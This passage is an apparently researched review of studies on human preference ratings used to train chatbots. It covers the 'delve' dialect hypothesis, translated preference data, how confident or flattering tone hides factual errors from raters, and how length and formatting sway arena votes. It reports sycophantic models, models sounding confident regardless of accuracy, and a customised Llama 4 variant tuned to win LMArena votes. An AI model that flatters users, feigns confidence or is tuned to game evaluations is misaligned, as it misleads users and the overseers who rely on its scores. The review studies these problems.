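The same year, the investor Paul Graham posted about receiving a pitch that contained "delve", which he took as a sign of AI. *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) describes the backlash, much of it from Nigerians, for whom the word is fairly ordinary. *Delving Into Reader's Digest*, an essay in Flaming Hydra, speculates that Nigerians picked it up from that magazine. Alex Hern had meanwhile suggested in a Guardian column that outsourced African labour was shaping AI's English. The argument is that "delve" is more common in the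 English of countries like Nigeria, where AI companies hire raters because wages are low, that these raters choose answers that sound like good English to them, and that RLHF then makes chatbots write that way.

The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for any of its steps. Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from many countries, for "delve" and 20 other words that ChatGPT overuses. They found no variety of English in which these words were especially common. This is weak evidence against the argument, because most varieties have only about a million words in the corpus and "delve" appears around twice per million words in ordinary news text. If Nigerians used it twice as often as everyone else, the Nigerian section would contain perhaps four examples instead of two.

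Juzek and Ward found that "delves" was rare in the kinds of text that models probably learn from. It appeared between 0.3 and 3.2 times per million words in Wikipedia, news, and scientific abstracts, compared with 183 in GPT-3.5's output. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots picked up the word from the large amount of internet text by Nigerians rather than from raters.

It is also unclear whether Africans ranked ChatGPT's answers in any numbers. In the best-known report on African workers and ChatGPT, the TIME investigation *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reported that about three dozen employees of the outsourcing company Sama labelled sexual abuse, hate speech and violence in passages of text. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector for toxic text. This work did not involve ranking answers, so it gave the workers no opportunity to reward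 a chatbot for its vocabulary. OpenAI doesn't name its outsourcing companies, so other Africans may have done the ranking, but none of the three most common nationalities in the InstructGPT survey was African.

### Do people prefer texts with these words?

Juzek and Ward ran two experiments to find out. In 2024 they showed 201 people in India pairs of abstracts about the same research, both written by GPT-3.5, one with several of the 21 overused words and one without. Participants had no clear preference overall. When the first sentence contained "delve", they chose the version without the overused words about eight percentage points more often than chance. The argument predicts the opposite, but by then many people had learned to associate "delve" with AI. Some of the abstracts with the overused words were also probably worse, because GPT-3.5 had to use those words whether or not they fitted.

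For the second experiment in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) used a better method to make the pairs. They had two versions of a small Llama model finish 9,853 abstracts, one with preference training and other tuning, and one without. The tuned version used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the untuned one, with similar increases for hundreds of other words. The researchers then had the tuned model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, and paired versions that had many of these words with versions of similar length that had few. They kept the 30 pairs with the largest differences. They also excluded every version containing "delve" or any of the other 20 words from their first study, because readers might recognise them.

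Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, and excluded 187, mostly for failing attention checks. The remaining participants made 4,039 choices and picked the version with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time, a Bradley–Terry gap of about 0.1. They argue that training on very many choices could turn this slight preference into a strong habit.

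The preference may not be real, however. Their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, even though each person made up to 20 of them. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but its reported significance test compares 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. The same figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95% range from roughly 49% to 55%, so an even split is still possible.

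Participants chose the version with more suspect words 54.5% of the time when "nuanced" wasn't among them and 46.6% of the time when it was. The researchers had not planned to test for this pattern and noticed it afterwards. Perhaps "nuanced" had started to sound like AI as well.

Neither experiment tests the original claim, because the first had no African participants and the second left out "delve". Neither included British or American raters for comparison, so even a solid preference in the second experiment wouldn't show that Africans like these words more than other people do. Juzek and Ward acknowledge this and list several other possible explanations. Raters tend to be young, and they may prefer words that were already becoming more common before chatbots arrived, as almost all of the overused words were. Raters in a hurry, skimming an unfamiliar text, may also take certain words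 as a sign of quality. If so, the overuse of "delve" would show that presentation sways raters in general, and where they come from would matter much less.

Raters working in a second language might rely more on such signs, because it takes them longer to check what a text means. This would be easy to test by giving first-language and second-language raters the same English pairs and time limit. Neither Juzek and Ward nor Kirk and colleagues made that comparison, although English was probably a second language for many of their participants.

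The overused words also change from model to model. GPT-4o-mini wrote "delves" 23 times per million words, far less than GPT-3.5, but use of "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. A stable dialect preference among raters would probably not produce these changes. But OpenAI may have deliberately trained the model away from "delve", or its raters may have grown tired of the word.

As of October 2026, the question was still open. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* and called preference training a plausible contributor, but said the mechanism was unsettled. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes a different habit, the emphatic correction that begins "Not X", to RLHF, but states that this is an inference. To settle the question for "delve", a developer would have to release its raters' choices, their countries and the answers they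 saw. Anyone could then check whether Nigerian raters chose answers containing "delve" more often than other raters who saw the same pairs.

### Choices made in a language, and choices translated into it

A developer with many rater choices in English and few in Korean can translate the English ones. Suppose raters chose a wrong answer about thawing chicken because they liked its friendly opening line. Korean verb endings show how polite or familiar the speaker is being, and a translation program might make that line far too familiar for a stranger. The translated data would still label the answer as the better one, though a Korean speaker might find it rude.

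Translating raters' choices into another language is of little use for some questions, because the right answer depends on the country. One of Whitehouse and colleagues' prompts asks how to request a second helping politely at a family gathering in the user's country. An American rater's choice between two English answers doesn't show what would be polite in Egypt.

Translated data is nevertheless common. Whitehouse and colleagues compare five multilingual preference datasets, including their own, and three of them use translated prompts that were not written for any particular place. One of the three, M-RewardBench, also translates the answers. It measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers when both have been translated into one of 23 languages other than English (*CroCo*, 2026). A low score in one of these languages might mean that the reward model handles the language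 badly, that the translation spoiled the better answer, or that native speakers would have disagreed with the original choice.

For their own dataset, Whitehouse and colleagues had native speakers adapt each prompt to local life, and AI models then answered in the local language. At least three native speakers scored each pair of answers from 1 to 5. The raters agreed very closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for tone and 0.84 for facts about the local context, roughly twice what Ali and colleagues found for toxicity. So raters can agree on tone, but these raters had passed a screening test, followed detailed scoring guides, and received feedback from experts in each language. The guides probably account for part of their agreement.

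A direct comparison of native and translated preferences would have native speakers judge pairs in their own language and measure how often they agree with the choices carried over from English. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) instead compares ways of using reward models to score answers in languages including Spanish, Russian, German and French, with 100 pairs per language. Scores for translated answers were unreliable, which the researchers attributed to distortion in the translation. Surprisingly, a reward model trained on multilingual votes from the public Chatbot Arena was less accurate on average than a method that used an English-trained model to score the original answers.

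For that second result, GPT-4o decided which answers were better, so the apparent evidence against native data reflects GPT-4o's preferences. Spanish or Russian speakers might have chosen differently. Whitehouse and colleagues found that AI judges are a poor substitute for native speakers. Without extra training, the best one matched the native raters' verdict of win, loss or tie only 59% of the time. When the team used an AI judge to improve a small model's answers, other AI judges rated the improvement 0.6 points higher than human raters did. Votes from sites such as the French arena Compar:IA avoid translation.

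### Story morals in 14 languages

Translation can also be useful because it lets people in many countries judge the same material. For *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country with its own main language, and machine-translated every summary into all 14 languages. People from those countries then wrote morals for the stories. Reading a summary in translation rather than in the original language had no detectable effect on how similar two people's morals were.

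For five of the stories, new participants then read a summary in their own language and chose between two morals. The morals varied in whether they belonged to that story or a different one, and whether they were written by someone from the participant's own country and language group. In this task, over more than 2,100 choices, participants strongly preferred morals that fitted the story and only slightly preferred morals from their own culture.

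The study provides less evidence about language itself because Wu and Piper put all the morals through the same translation steps to make the comparison fair. This would have removed much of the wording that marks a text as local, educated or foreign. Each moral is also only about a sentence long, which leaves little room for tone.

Participants also preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every condition, including when the human moral fitted the story and came from their own culture. The AI morals' smoother writing may be part of the reason. They also stated widely shared values more plainly. When GPT-4o labelled the morals for ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, 36% of the human morals received no label, compared with under 3% of the AI morals. GPT-4o's morals also varied less between languages than people's did. For one story, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals included "justice".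 Training on these participants' choices would therefore favour morals that are much the same across languages, even though the participants slightly preferred morals from their own culture.

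## Does a confident or flattering tone hide factual errors from raters?

A confident tone probably hides some errors from raters. In the two experiments that varied tone most directly, people reported fewer mistakes in AI answers that sounded confident. The evidence about flattery is weaker, because raters only slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, and the user is often right.

A confident or flattering tone may keep a rater from noticing an error, or the rater may notice it and pick the answer anyway because it is more pleasant to read. Most of the evidence points to unnoticed errors.

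### How much does an error lower a score?

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first studied which faults lower an answer's score. They listed ten types of error, including factual mistakes, repetition, going off topic, refusing a reasonable request and misrepresenting the user's own text. They then collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four AI models. One group of crowdworkers marked the types of error in each text. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked.

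The team used a regression to connect the two sets of judgements:

predicted score = *s* − *w*₁*e*₁ − *w*₂*e*₂ − … − *w*₁₀*e*₁₀

Here *s* is the score of a text without errors. Each *e* is 1 if raters reported that type of error and 0 if they didn't, and each *w* is the number of points the error subtracts from the score. Lasso regression sets a weight to zero if the error doesn't help to predict the score. Six types had nonzero weights, and the other four were also the rarest. Refusals lowered the score the most, and factual errors lowered it by much less.

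The true penalty for a factual error may be larger than this. Raters agreed less about factual errors than about any other type (0.64 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals), and unreliable labels shrink the weights in a regression. The regression also includes only the errors that raters noticed.

Planting the errors avoids this problem. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some were correct and some wrong, their length was about 50 or 100 words, and some had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. One badly wrong answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mix of flute-playing and yoga. In the United States, 377 crowdworkers compared the versions in pairs, and 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking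 country judged 200 of the same pairs.

The results are Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry scores on the scale used in chess. A version rated 100 points above another is expected to win 64% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers' rating | Graduates' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
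| Correct, with grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, half the length | 970 | 1029 |

Crowdworkers would prefer an answer with several major errors to a short correct one 58% of the time. They would prefer a full-length correct answer to the one with major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for graduates.

Wu and Aji's results are weak evidence that crowdworkers care more about length and grammar than about truth. The ratings are so close together that many crowdworkers may hardly have read the answers, and answers with major errors and answers with bad grammar are only ten points apart. When asked about accuracy alone, crowdworkers still rated the short answers with major errors (955) almost as highly as the short correct ones (963), so they seem to have missed the errors rather than noticed and excused them. The study doesn't show whether tone played any part, because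 Wu and Aji didn't vary how confident the answers sounded.

### The effect of sounding sure

Hosking and colleagues varied tone in a second experiment with 1,500 new answers. They instructed the models to respond either cautiously, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", or authoritatively and persuasively, like someone who knows the topic very well. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. Raters saw the answers but not the instructions.

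Such instructions might change how many errors a model actually makes, so the authors checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The table leaves out cases where the model refused to answer.

| Hidden instruction | Answers in which raters reported a factual error | Answers in which the authors found one | Raters' figure as a share of the authors' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
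| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Raters reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, but the authors found the most there. Misrepresentations of the user's text followed the same pattern. Complex language had no comparable effect. Raters reported factual errors in 5.1% of the simply worded answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, and the authors also found somewhat fewer in the complex ones.

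The error percentages from the paper's own checks come from small samples. They match 6 errors in 48 answers, 12 in 59 and 14 in 57, so assertive answers may not have contained more errors than the others. The safer conclusion is that raters' error reports fell by more than two thirds between the cautious and the assertive answers, and nothing in those checks suggests that actual errors fell too.

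The experiment has other limits. The authors knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so the instructions changed more than tone. The models date from 2023, and raters might do even worse with the subtler mistakes that current models make. All the raters were native English speakers, though the title of a later paper, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), suggests the problem isn't confined to English.

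Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, came closer to changing only the tone. They showed each of 800 crowdworkers a picture, a description of a situation, and an AI model's explanation of whether someone's conduct was acceptable. Most of the explanations had a planted flaw, either a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers swapped individual words so that the same explanation contained "might" and "perhaps" in one version and "definitely" and "without doubt" in another.

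Participants said the reasoning contained an error 50.4% of the time when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. These figures appear to include explanations without a planted flaw, because all three are below the roughly 58% rate at which participants reported errors in flawed explanations. The rate for the other explanations was about 16%, so some of the ten-point drop between hedged and confident wording may reflect fewer false alarms. But Park and colleagues found the largest drop for explanations with a missing step, so confident wording did lead people to overlook real flaws.

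The effect is much smaller than in the earlier experiment. Swapping a few words is a weaker treatment than telling a model to write persuasively. The tasks also differed. The 2025 participants judged reasoning about moral situations, where it is harder to say what counts as a mistake.

### Do raters like confidence?

In the data from Hosking and colleagues, an answer's assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with its overall quality score, so one rating can statistically account for about 46% of the variation in the other. As the authors acknowledge, this doesn't show that confidence causes high scores, because good answers may simply sound more confident. The correlation is also hard to interpret because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and most people would call a good answer persuasive whatever its tone.

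When Park and colleagues varied the tone of the explanations themselves, confident wording made people less likely to report flaws but did not significantly increase trust or agreement with the AI's verdict. Agreement averaged 3.70 out of 7 for hedged explanations and 3.78 for confident ones, and trust averaged 2.56 and 2.70, respectively.

Labelling an answer as confident may slightly raise how accurate people think it is. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of chatbots that display how reliable their answers are, people rated the accuracy of answers labelled "high confidence" at 3.77 on average, compared with 3.62 for those labelled "low confidence". Whether the answer was correct affected ratings by about the same amount. The title of *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) suggests that confidence can also put people off.

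In real preference data, raters seem to dislike hedging more than they like expressions of certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched for phrases like "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure" in four datasets used to train a reward model. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. In direct comparisons, plain statements did better than either.

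Raters who prefer plain statements are still favoring answers that sound confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 Americans only the beginning of an AI agent's answer to a hard geography question and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on it about 90% of the time when it began with an expression of certainty, and about as often when it began with a plain phrase like "The answer is". When it began with a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

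The differences in the preference data are small, and nobody checked whether the hedged answers were true. Models may hedge more when they are more likely to be wrong, in which case raters were right to reject many of those answers. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so some of the choices may not come from people.

Reward models are more strongly biased against hedging. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every reward model tested scored wrong answers stated directly above wrong answers stated with uncertainty. Since both answers were wrong, this preference is a mistake, though raters may not be its only source. When the correct answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

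### Answers that agree with the user

Flattery became a public issue in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy and had suspected for some time that raters were partly responsible.

The best-known evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a preference dataset published by Anthropic and had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred when the others stayed the same. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, and truthfulness also helped, but no feature changed the chance by more than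 about six percentage points.

To test this directly, the same researchers wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Without using the internet, five crowdworkers per prompt chose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that convincingly agreed with it. They usually preferred the explanation, but less reliably for misconceptions that an AI model rated as plausible.

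This was a hard test because the researchers generated 4,096 sycophantic answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best. It also tested persuasion more than flattery, since the crowdworkers were judging answers to someone else and the agreeable answer didn't flatter them. Many paid raters also judge answers to other people, unlike arena voters, who judge answers to their own prompts.

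In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, refined the question by separating sycophancy from agreement with a user who is right. They had an AI model judge whether the user's claims were sound and how far each answer supported those claims. They applied this method to the Anthropic dataset, votes from Chatbot Arena, and the five-country Community Alignment dataset.

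| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap between more and less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable. When the user made a valid factual claim, the preference was about 14 points in both the Anthropic and the Chatbot Arena data. But on invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena voters therefore favoured answers that endorsed such claims, and those answers may have been telling them they were right about their own lives. The three datasets differ in their prompts and instructions as well as their raters, so we can't tell from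 the study which of these matters most.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested how people respond when they are the ones being flattered. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an "objective" one instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two instructed to flatter the user to different degrees, and one with no special instructions. They assigned each of 200 Americans to one version, and the participants discussed a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and the moderation of social media with it.

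Participants rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most flattering one. They were also less satisfied with the objective version than with any other. But in a separate benchmark where a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the objective version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the uninstructed version and 8.7% for the most flattering one.

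The accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks, so nobody in the study chose a falsehood over the truth. The instructions changed the model's warmth as well as how much it agreed, so participants may have disliked the objective version's manner rather than its disagreement. Neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the uninstructed model, which was already quite sycophantic.

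### Popular advice and useful advice

If people could tell which answers helped them, they would prefer the most useful ones. *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) compared the usefulness and popularity of advice in the same task. In the study, 98 people judged 40 claims true or false, such as whether the series *How I Met Your Mother* is set in Los Angeles. After a first guess, participants could ask for advice and change their answer, and then they learned whether they had been right.

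The advice came in eight styles, including direct statements of the key evidence, step-by-step reasoning, and questions. Another style, which the researchers call alternative framing, surrounded the relevant facts with related but distracting detail. Some styles were deliberately misleading or absurd. For example, one piece of advice described the noble gases as generous and mild-mannered.

Participants preferred alternative framing to every other style, and some praised it as quick and uncomplicated. It raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by about 22 points, but it and direct evidence ranked only in the middle for popularity. The paper is inconsistent about which of those two helped most. Even the absurd advice raised accuracy by about 18 points. People also became more confident after every style of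 advice, even after the questions, which didn't improve accuracy.

The study is too small to rank the styles reliably. Each one appeared with only five claims, always the same five, so a style could do well because its claims were easy. Of the 40 claims, 26 were false, which means any advice that made people suspicious would tend to raise their accuracy. Several styles also left out or altered information, so the study doesn't isolate tone. It does show that people can favour a kind of advice that isn't the most helpful, even when they get immediate feedback on their answers.

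### Why tone is easier to judge than truth

Raters can perceive tone without effort. Anyone who reads Answer B about the chicken can tell at once that it is friendly and confident, but they have to search to find out whether it is true. A rater who skips the search saves time and rarely faces consequences. Hosking and colleagues suggest that raters under these conditions look for shortcuts and judge what is easy to see.

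Their own experiment fits this explanation. They told the raters checking for errors to use Wikipedia or Google, and paid them £0.60 per pair of answers. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven types of error. When the models had no special instructions, these raters reported about a fifth as many factual errors as the authors found.

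People also catch more errors when the evidence is in front of them. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues caught 69% of contradictions, which are visible in the text, and 66% of invented details, which they could check against the picture. They caught only 39% of missing steps, because a reader has to think of the step to notice that it is missing.

Participants who reported a flaw rated their trust in the AI at 1.99 out of 7 on average. Those who missed the flaw gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for flawless explanations. People seem to penalise errors once they notice them, but part of the difference may arise because people who already distrust an explanation have more reason to look for mistakes.

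The effort of checking may not be the whole explanation. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These were off topic but no more likely to be false, yet raters reported more factual errors in them. A bad general impression had affected their judgement of the facts, and a good impression might lead raters to report fewer errors. Researchers could test this by giving raters the relevant facts alongside each pair of answers. If tone matters only because checking takes effort, its effect should disappear.

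### Isn't confidence a fair cue?

People often sound confident because they know what they are talking about, so raters have some reason to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy. There is some evidence that confident chatbot answers are also more likely to be right. Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 multiple-choice questions with four options, mostly using prompts that encouraged the models to say how sure they were. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers.

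Suppose a rater knows nothing about the subject and always picks the confident answer over the hedged one. If the two answers are right or wrong independently, the confident one alone is right in 0.53 × 0.68, or 36%, of pairs, and the hedged one alone in 0.47 × 0.32, or 15%. When exactly one answer is right, the rater picks it about 71% of the time. A rater who checks a share *c* of such pairs properly and goes by tone in the rest will be right in

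*c* + (1 − *c*) × *t*

of them, where *t* is how often the more confident answer is the right one. With *c* at 20% and *t* at 71%, that comes to 77%. If confidence carries no information, *t* is 50% and the figure falls to 60%.

So the value of the cue depends on the model, and models can sound confident without knowing more, as they did under the hidden instructions in the 2023 experiment. According to research reviewed in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models' written hedges don't reliably reflect their internal confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% across tasks, however good their explanations were.

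Training can also make a confident tone useless as a sign of accuracy. If raters reward confidence whether or not an answer is true, a model can earn higher scores by sounding confident about everything. Raters who rely on tone also add little to the training data, since software can detect a confident tone, whereas developers need raters to check the answers.

Confident language can still help people when chatbots reserve it for correct answers. Zhou and colleagues also ran a 50-round trivia game in which people decided whether to rely on an AI agent's answers and learned each time whether they had decided well. When the agent expressed certainty only about correct answers and doubt only about wrong ones, participants made the right decision 97% of the time.

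In another version, the agent was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds, and participants relied on those wrong answers 73% of the time. Once the agent's tone matched its accuracy again, they made the right decision in only 86% of rounds, compared with 98% for participants who had instead seen five correct answers expressed with too much doubt. Each version had only 25 participants, all in the United States, but the gap suggests that a few confident errors harm later decisions more than a few unnecessary hedges do.

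## How much do formatting and length sway votes, compared with accuracy?

On public ranking sites, being badly wrong loses an answer more votes than plain formatting does, but much greater length can make up for a small error. This is the best current estimate, from a November 2026 analysis of about 128,000 votes. An important weakness is that people voted on whatever answers the models happened to write, rather than comparing the same answer with and without bold headings. People tend to pick longer and more heavily formatted answers, but we can't tell why from these votes.

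### How style control works

The best-known ranking site is LMArena (originally Chatbot Arena, now Arena). In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked near the top, above models that many people considered more capable. The Interconnects newsletter article *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reviews the model's contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gives two reasons for the ranking. GPT-4o-mini wrote in a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, and Claude refused too many requests.

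That August, the site's operators introduced style control, which they explain in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). Style control adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model for each measured feature of the two answers:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* + *g*₁*z*₁ + *g*₂*z*₂ + *g*₃*z*₃ + *g*₄*z*₄)))

Here *a* and *b* are the two models' scores. Each *z* is the difference between the answers in one feature (length, headers, bold text or lists), and each *g* is the weight of that feature. For length, LMSYS starts from

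(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so that 40 words against 20 counts as a large difference (0.33) and 520 against 500 as a tiny one (0.02). The result is on a scale where one unit is one standard deviation, a fairly typical gap between two answers.

A regression estimates the scores and weights together. Since every model has its own score, the weight for length depends on whether a model wins more often when its answer is longer than usual relative to its opponent's, not on whether the model generally writes long answers.

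In its regression, LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length. If models A and B beat each other equally often, but A's answers are always one standard deviation longer, A's score must be 0.249 lower than B's for the regression to predict an even contest. Part of A's success is thus attributed to length.

A weight of 0.249 raises the odds of winning by 28%, which turns an even contest into a 56% chance of winning. The weights for lists, headers and bold text were all about 0.03 or less, which would raise that chance to at most 51%. These weights were two to four times as large when the regression left out length, because long answers usually contain more formatting.

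With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that style control does not cleanly separate style from substance. For instance, a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, in which case adjusting for length removes credit the model deserves.

### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. The announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, attributed this score to an "experimental chat version". People could only download a different version, which ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it a few days later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

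LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental.

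Style control moved the experimental version only from second to fifth. The remaining gap between it and the other version, in 32nd place, suggests that style control missed much of what Meta had changed. At the time, it did not measure emoji or tone. However, the two versions may have differed in more than presentation, and The Decoder notes that the score differences between models were often marginal, so the original gap of 30 places may exaggerate how much the versions differed.

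LMArena later added both in *Sentiment Control*. The experimental Llama and Grok-3 dropped further, and the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, and Arena suggests that some of these users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. Adjusting for tone in those cases would penalise a model for following instructions.

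The downloadable version's low rank with voters also reflects more than its ability. At release, it ranked 15th of 101 models on an index that combines many capability tests, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. The two rankings cover different models, so they aren't directly comparable, but the model probably did better on tests than with voters.

### Bold text in 137,000 French votes

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is the most detailed study of formatting. It analysed 137,113 French-language votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs and that Zilinskas works for. The team dropped ties and measured only the text that users could see when they voted, because some conversations continued afterwards.

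Bold text had the strongest relationship with winning of the five kinds of formatting measured. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for the models and the other formatting. That corresponds to about a 54% chance of winning instead of 50%, or 74% instead of 70%.

The estimate depends heavily on what else the regression includes.

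| Estimate for one standard deviation more bold text | Increase in odds | An even contest becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text alone | 27.0% | 56% |
| With other formatting included | 19.0% | 54% |
| With length and language also included | 11.0% | 53% |
| The same, for votes after one user message | 15.8% | 54% |
| The same, for votes after two or more messages | 3.1% | 51% |

Only 127,092 votes had all the measurements needed for the last three rows. On those votes, the estimate with formatting alone was 20.4%, so the fall to 11.0% comes from adding length and language, not from dropping votes. Length was independently associated with 8.3% higher odds per standard deviation. But long answers also contain more bold text and lists, and a regression can't cleanly separate the effects of features that nearly always occur together.

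Varied vocabulary had a stronger association than bold text, at 16.8%. Zilinskas and colleagues measured variety as the share of different words in each stretch of 50 words, and they warn that technical terms and other specific language can raise this share. The measure may therefore partly reflect whether an answer contains specific information, not just how it is presented.

The relationship between bold text and winning nearly disappeared in longer conversations. People may rely on appearance when they have seen only one answer from each model, and pay less attention to it once they have watched both models follow instructions and respond to corrections. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or habits. The fall may also be partly due to how the researchers counted formatting. They added it up across the whole conversation, so a lead of 20 bold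 phrases might all be in one answer or be spread over five, where it would be harder to notice.

Adjusting for formatting moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's live site, which has slightly different data, turning on style control in July 2026 moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st. Scores changed much less than ranks. Scores adjusted for formatting alone had a correlation of 0.985 with unadjusted scores, so many models were close enough in score for a small adjustment to reorder them.

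### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations make an answer look reliable, and they also let the reader check its claims. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on 13 models over seven weeks, from a section of LMArena where the models search the web and cite the pages they use. Answers with more citations tended to win.

Miroyan and colleagues tested whether the quality of citations affected votes. They used an AI pipeline on about 800 conversations to split each answer into claims, open the cited pages and label each page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. They then added the number of citations of each type to a Bradley–Terry model. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. Either weight raises a 50% chance of winning to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

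With only 800 conversations, the safest conclusion is that voters did not noticeably penalise irrelevant citations. They may have seen the citations without opening them. But an irrelevant citation doesn't make the claim false, and some of the irrelevant pages were about a related subject or came close to supporting the claim. Longer answers also tend to have more citations of every type, so the number of irrelevant citations may partly reflect length.

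Another of the team's tests suggests that voters do reward better information. The team entered two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary arena, one with web search and one without, and hid the citations. Neither version clearly won over 544 contests, but voters preferred the version with search on questions that asked for a fact. Its answers were probably more accurate, though exact dates and figures may also impress people who don't check them.

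For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang had 34 raters judge answers from four AI search engines in early 2023. YouChat's answers seemed the most helpful to raters, scoring 4.62 out of 5, but only 64% of its citations supported the statements they were attached to. Bing Chat had the lowest helpfulness score, 4.34, and the best citations, with 90% supporting their statements. Across the four engines, perceived helpfulness and citation quality had a correlation of −0.96. This result is sometimes read as evidence that people prefer badly sourced answers.

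That correlation is based on just four averages, and the raters couldn't see the citations when they judged helpfulness, so bad citations can't have affected their ratings. Liu and colleagues suggest that Bing Chat often copied sentences from its sources, which made its citations accurate but its answers less relevant to the question. The study does show that an answer can seem very helpful even if its sources don't support it.

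### Accuracy and presentation in one model

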